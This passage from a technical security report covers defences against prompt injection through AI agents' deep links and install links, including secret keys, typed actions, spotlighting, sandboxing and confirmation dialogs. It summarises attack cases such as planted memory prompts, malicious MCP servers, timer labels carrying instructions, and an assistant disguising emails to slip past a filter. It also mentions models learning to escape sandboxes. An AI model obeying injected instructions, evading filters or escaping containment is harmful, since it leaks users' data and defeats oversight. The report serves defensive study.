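OpenClaw's Mac app lets people set up their own automations with links that start the agent without approval. According to OpenClaw's *macOS app*, these links must contain a valid secret key. If the key is missing, the app asks the user to confirm the request, limits its length and ignores any fields that specify where to deliver the agent's answer.

The key gives the app a secret to check, much as PKCE does for a returning login link. Requiring the key would have stopped strangers' links from running automatically in Claude Desktop, Comet and Copilot. A "summarise" button on a public website can't include the key, because the site doesn't have its visitors' keys, so the user would still have to approve those requests.

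Anyone who gets a copy of the link also gets the key. Copies may end up in a shared script, a note or a browser's history. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't mention tying a key to one request, so a thief could apparently put the key in a new link with a different request, and the agent would carry it out without approval if the user opened that link.

The Mac app can limit the agent itself by keeping a list of programs the agent may run and asking the user about any others. This check applies to the command, whatever started the session, so a stolen key shouldn't bypass it. But the check covers only commands on the Mac, so an agent connected to a mailbox could still read or send messages. The list also grows each time the user clicks "Always Allow".

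The advisory for OpenClaw's earlier dialog flaw, CVE Program's *OpenClaw macOS deep link confirmation truncation can conceal executed agent message* (2026), recommends using unattended links only for trusted personal automations. *Clawdbot macOS Companion (menu bar + gateway broker)*, a draft specification by steipete (2025) from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, has the app store the key on the Mac and show it in the debug settings. Saving each automation's request in the app and giving each one a separate key would be safer, because someone who stole a key could then run that one task but not write a new one.

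### Typed actions

A typed action is a function that an app declares by name, with a fixed set of parameters. A calendar app might declare "create an event", with a title and a start time. Software can then check that the start time is a time, which restores some of the strict parsing that worked for meeting numbers.

If a "summarise" link could contain only that action and a page's address, it could not include instructions to remember the company or search the user's mailbox. This restriction would have stopped both the hidden text in Claude's web chat and the advertisers' prompts. But it would also rule out the detailed prompts that make runbook links useful, and the page itself could still contain instructions for the agent.

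Apple, Google and Microsoft all offer typed actions for agents. An agent usually calls them through the operating system, without a link.

| System | What it provides | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Intents | Actions from apps, for Siri and other system features | Siri's model, among others | The system may ask the user to confirm a risky action or unlock the device |
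| Android's AppFunctions | Functions from apps, for agents on the phone | Apps and agents with a special permission | Google requires confirmation for sensitive actions such as purchases |
| Windows' App Actions | Actions with inputs such as documents, photos and text | The apps a developer lists, or any app | An action that launches an agent should open a window where the user can interact with it |
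| MCP on Windows | Tools from MCP servers in a Windows registry | Agents that the user or an administrator allows | Windows runs the servers in a separate environment by default |

Apple explains its confirmation system in most detail. According to Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), it works like this:

1. A developer bases an action on one of Apple's schemas, which are standard descriptions of common actions such as deleting photos. The schema comes with information about the action's risks.
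2. Siri's model chooses an action and fills in its parameters.
3. Before the action runs, separate software combines its known risks with the current state of the device.
4. If the risk is high, the system asks the user. If the user declines, the action never starts.

A schema also determines whether an action works on a locked device, and developers can make that rule stricter but not weaker. Custom actions can run while the device is locked by default, according to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*. In *requestConfirmation()*, Apple tells developers to ask the user before doing anything destructive or unsafe. Developers can configure these checks for custom actions themselves, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

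Android's version is less widely available. Google introduced AppFunctions on the Android Developers Blog in February 2026 as an early-stage, on-device counterpart to MCP. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* still describes the feature as experimental, with the full system open to only a limited number of apps and agents. As of May 2026, only trusted testers could use it with Gemini. InfoQ (2026) reports that users can watch the agent's progress and take over from it.

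### When a parameter is free text

Many typed actions have at least one parameter that accepts any text, such as the body of a message or a search query. In one of Google's examples, an action searches the user's email with whatever query the agent supplies. The phone can check that the query is text, but it can't check whether the user wanted the search.

Apple points out that even a kitchen timer can be a risk, because its label is free text. An attacker who has misled the model could have it write further instructions in the label. When the user later asks in a new conversation which timers are running, the model reads those instructions. Apple therefore doesn't exempt timers from confirmation, and uses the device's current state to decide whether to ask the user.

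Apple distinguishes between an attacker who makes the model choose the wrong action and one who changes the details of the right action, for example by redirecting a message meant for the user's mother. Declaring actions in advance helps more against the first attack, because software can refuse to delete a photo when the user asked for a summary, but it can't tell from the declared action whether a message's recipient is correct.

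Agent Launchers on Windows let one app start another app's agent and send it a whole prompt. Microsoft builds them on App Actions, which it describes as taking typed inputs, but its *Get started with Agent Launchers on Windows* requires only an agent name and a prompt, both plain text. In its sample, any app may call the action, and Windows delivers the prompt through a link with a custom scheme. The receiving app therefore has to be as careful with this prompt as with one from any other link. Opening a window shows the user that the agent has started, but doesn't make the agent wait for approval.

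### Labelling a link's text for the model

An app can put markers around untrusted text and instruct the model to treat it with suspicion, a technique called spotlighting. Apple recommends this for content such as public posts. In its framework for building agents, the markers last for only one run of the model, so the app has to add them again at every step or save them with the session's history.

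A link's prompt is harder to label than a public post because the prompt is also the request, and a model that ignored every instruction in it couldn't do anything useful. The label would need a narrower meaning, such as letting the agent answer the question but not search private data or save anything to memory. Such a rule could have blocked the advertisers' "remember this company" prompts.

The label that Anthropic puts on a link's prompt in Claude Code is for the user, and it disappears once the user sends the prompt.

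Apple calls spotlighting probabilistic, because an attacker may find wording that counteracts it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting and 11 other defences against prompt injection and related attacks by adapting attacks to each defence. In a set of simulated agent tasks, standard attacks on spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a public contest also found 265 successful attacks against it.

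Some newer models resist prompt injection much better, even without such labels. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 simulated tasks. In each task, an automated attacker tried to make the model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of tasks in which every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
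|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker in these tests. When weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Argon resisted 150 attempts in every task. An unchanged model's score can therefore fall when attackers get a better model.

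Real products may do better than these figures suggest. The researchers turned off Google's protections outside the Gemini models and chose harmless actions so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. But they put the hostile text in a tool's result, and a model may be less likely to resist a prompt from a link, because that prompt usually looks like the user's own.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine several layers of defence. They cite CaMeL and FIDES, research designs in which the software around the model enforces limits. For such designs to work with links, the app would need to record that a request came from a link. Otherwise, they might treat a stranger's prompt as trusted input.

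A filter outside the model can be very reliable at a narrow job. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could make a model reveal secrets. A filter on the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after between 247 and 277 rounds. An agent's private data is harder to filter because it can take almost any form. For example, Perplexity's safeguard missed a user's emails once Comet's assistant had disguised them.

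### Giving the agent less access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. A session opened by a link could start without access to the mailbox, memory or command line, and the agent could request each when the task requires it. Luz argues that an agent should get access for one task at a time and lose it when the task is done.

This wouldn't have stopped the prompts in SearchLeak and RovoBlast, but the attacker would have got much less. The drawback is that the user has to answer more questions, and tasks stall when the agent lacks something it needs.

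Microsoft is testing a form of this on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an "agent workspace" in which each agent has its own Windows account, so that Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. For six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, the user can always allow the agent access, never allow it, or have it ask each time. The feature is in preview and off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on.

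Many people keep most of their files in those folders, so choosing "always" exposes a lot of data. A separate Windows account also doesn't protect data that assistants such as Copilot and Rovo reach on a vendor's servers.

### Sandboxing tools and commands

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections running code can use. It is particularly useful for install links, because a malicious MCP server can start as soon as the user approves it.

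Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a public preview of MCP on Windows, with a registry where apps can list their servers. According to Microsoft, Windows normally runs these servers in a separate session under a separate account. They can't read the user's files without permission, use the user's saved credentials or control the user's open windows. These limits would have made the servers that researchers installed through links in Cursor and Dive far less dangerous.

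Cursor's install links, as Proofpoint described them, use Cursor's own settings file instead of this registry. Microsoft lists GitHub Copilot's agent modes in Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code among the agents that support the registry.

The preview also has gaps, which Microsoft documents:

- A contained server can use the internet, so it can send out anything it is able to read.
- Permission to read files goes to the whole host app. Once the user grants it for one server, every other server that the app uses gets it too.
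- Servers distributed as "MCP bundles" can't run in containment. A setting meant for testing lets them run with fewer protections.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, an early preview that lets developers restrict which files and network destinations an agent can access. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses it to contain model-generated code, and OpenClaw can run inside it on Windows. A harmful command from a link would still run, but the container's restrictions would limit what it could do.

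Microsoft also plans containers based on small virtual machines, partly because models are learning to escape from sandboxes. Even a sandbox that works as designed may have a permitted way out, as in the attack on Claude's web chat.

### Confirming the action itself

Unlike pre-fill, a confirmation just before an action can show the actual file, recipient or payment. In Apple's framework for building agents, the developer's code can run before every tool call and cancel it. In Apple's example, a tea-ordering app asks the user before each order, and if the user says no, the ordering tool doesn't run. The model can't bypass this check because the developer's code controls it.

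Requiring the user's approval before the agent sent data to an unfamiliar website would have interrupted RovoBlast. It would have helped less against SearchLeak, because the browser sent the data and the agent made no separate tool call that could have triggered the request.

A confirmation dialog has to show the whole action. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (July 2026) reports that the dialog OpenClaw shows before running a command could display only the beginning of a very long command, and OpenClaw would then run all of it. The developers have fixed this flaw, but they had already fixed the same kind of mistake in OpenClaw's link dialog in February.

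Questions also become less useful when they are frequent. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, most testers approved an obviously dangerous command. Apple's system tries to limit the number of questions by asking mainly about risky actions. Google's rule for purchases is simpler and easier for users to predict. Either approach could miss a harmful plan made of ordinary steps, since Kurakin and colleagues warn that tool calls that look harmless individually can cause damage in combination.

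### Checking who published a tool

For install links, Proofpoint recommends signed MCP servers from verified publishers. The publisher would sign the server's code, and the agent would check the signature and show the verified name before installing it. An attacker could then no longer use a link to pass off their own server as a Microsoft product.

A signature shows who published the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is safe. It also helps little if a store accepts misleading names, as Cursor's marketplace did with the fake Claude Code extension.

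Verification also creates extra work for small developers, and companies need a way to approve servers they wrote themselves. Windows has part of such a system, since Microsoft requires a contained server to belong to an installed package with its own identity, so Windows can identify the package it is running. Windsurf's curated registry goes further.

### What administrators can block

A company can make some of these decisions for its users. Microsoft says administrators can control which MCP servers each agent may use on Windows, and can log what passes between them. Other policies, available only in preview versions of Windows for businesses and schools, can turn off all the servers in the registry, only the remote ones, or the agent workspace.

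A list of permitted servers would have stopped CursorJack even after the user clicked "Install", provided that Cursor enforced the list. A policy for the Windows registry doesn't automatically cover an agent that keeps its own settings file. Administrators also need to review old approvals. Origin's *ODR* (2026), an outside analysis of the registry, reports that Windows stores users' consent decisions, so a mistaken approval can have lasting effects.

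Companies can also remove the URL handler. Anthropic provides a setting that stops Claude Code from registering its scheme, and an administrator can enforce it for everyone. On computers where the scheme had never been registered, the setting would have blocked attacks using the Claude Code flaw that Joernchen disclosed, even before a patch existed. It also covers links in mail and chat programs, which a browser's blocklist misses. But it applies only to links that open Claude Code in a terminal, because the Claude Code extension for Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop have separate handlers.

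An assistant's website has no handler to remove. A company could instead filter web addresses that contain a prompt, but that would also block prompts that colleagues share. Install links are easier to give up because programmers can add servers by hand. Blocking them is a sensible precaution while DeepJack, the flaw in Cursor's install dialog, may still be unpatched.

### How far the macro comparison goes

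Proofpoint's comparison with Office macros fits install links because in both cases a file or link from a stranger can start a program after a click that many people make out of habit. Just as Office restricts macros in files from the internet, an agent could refuse install links for unverified servers and require users to add those servers in its settings.

The marking itself is harder to copy for links. Windows attaches its mark to a file, so Office can check for it when someone opens the file later. A link normally reaches the receiving app with no record of its origin. Because the text arrives through its URL handler, the app could add its own mark, much as Anthropic's Claude Desktop treats any folder named in a link as untrusted. But a colleague's link and an attacker's would get the same mark, and the app would need a key or a verified publisher to tell them apart.

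The comparison is weakest for links that carry a prompt. Office can disable a document's macros and still display the document, but a prompt without its instructions is useless. The mark can also disappear when the model turns the prompt into a summary, a memory or a tool call, unless the software copies the mark to the new text. An app could mark everything produced in a session opened by a link. It could then ask the user before saving a planted memory, though it would also ask about many harmless ones.
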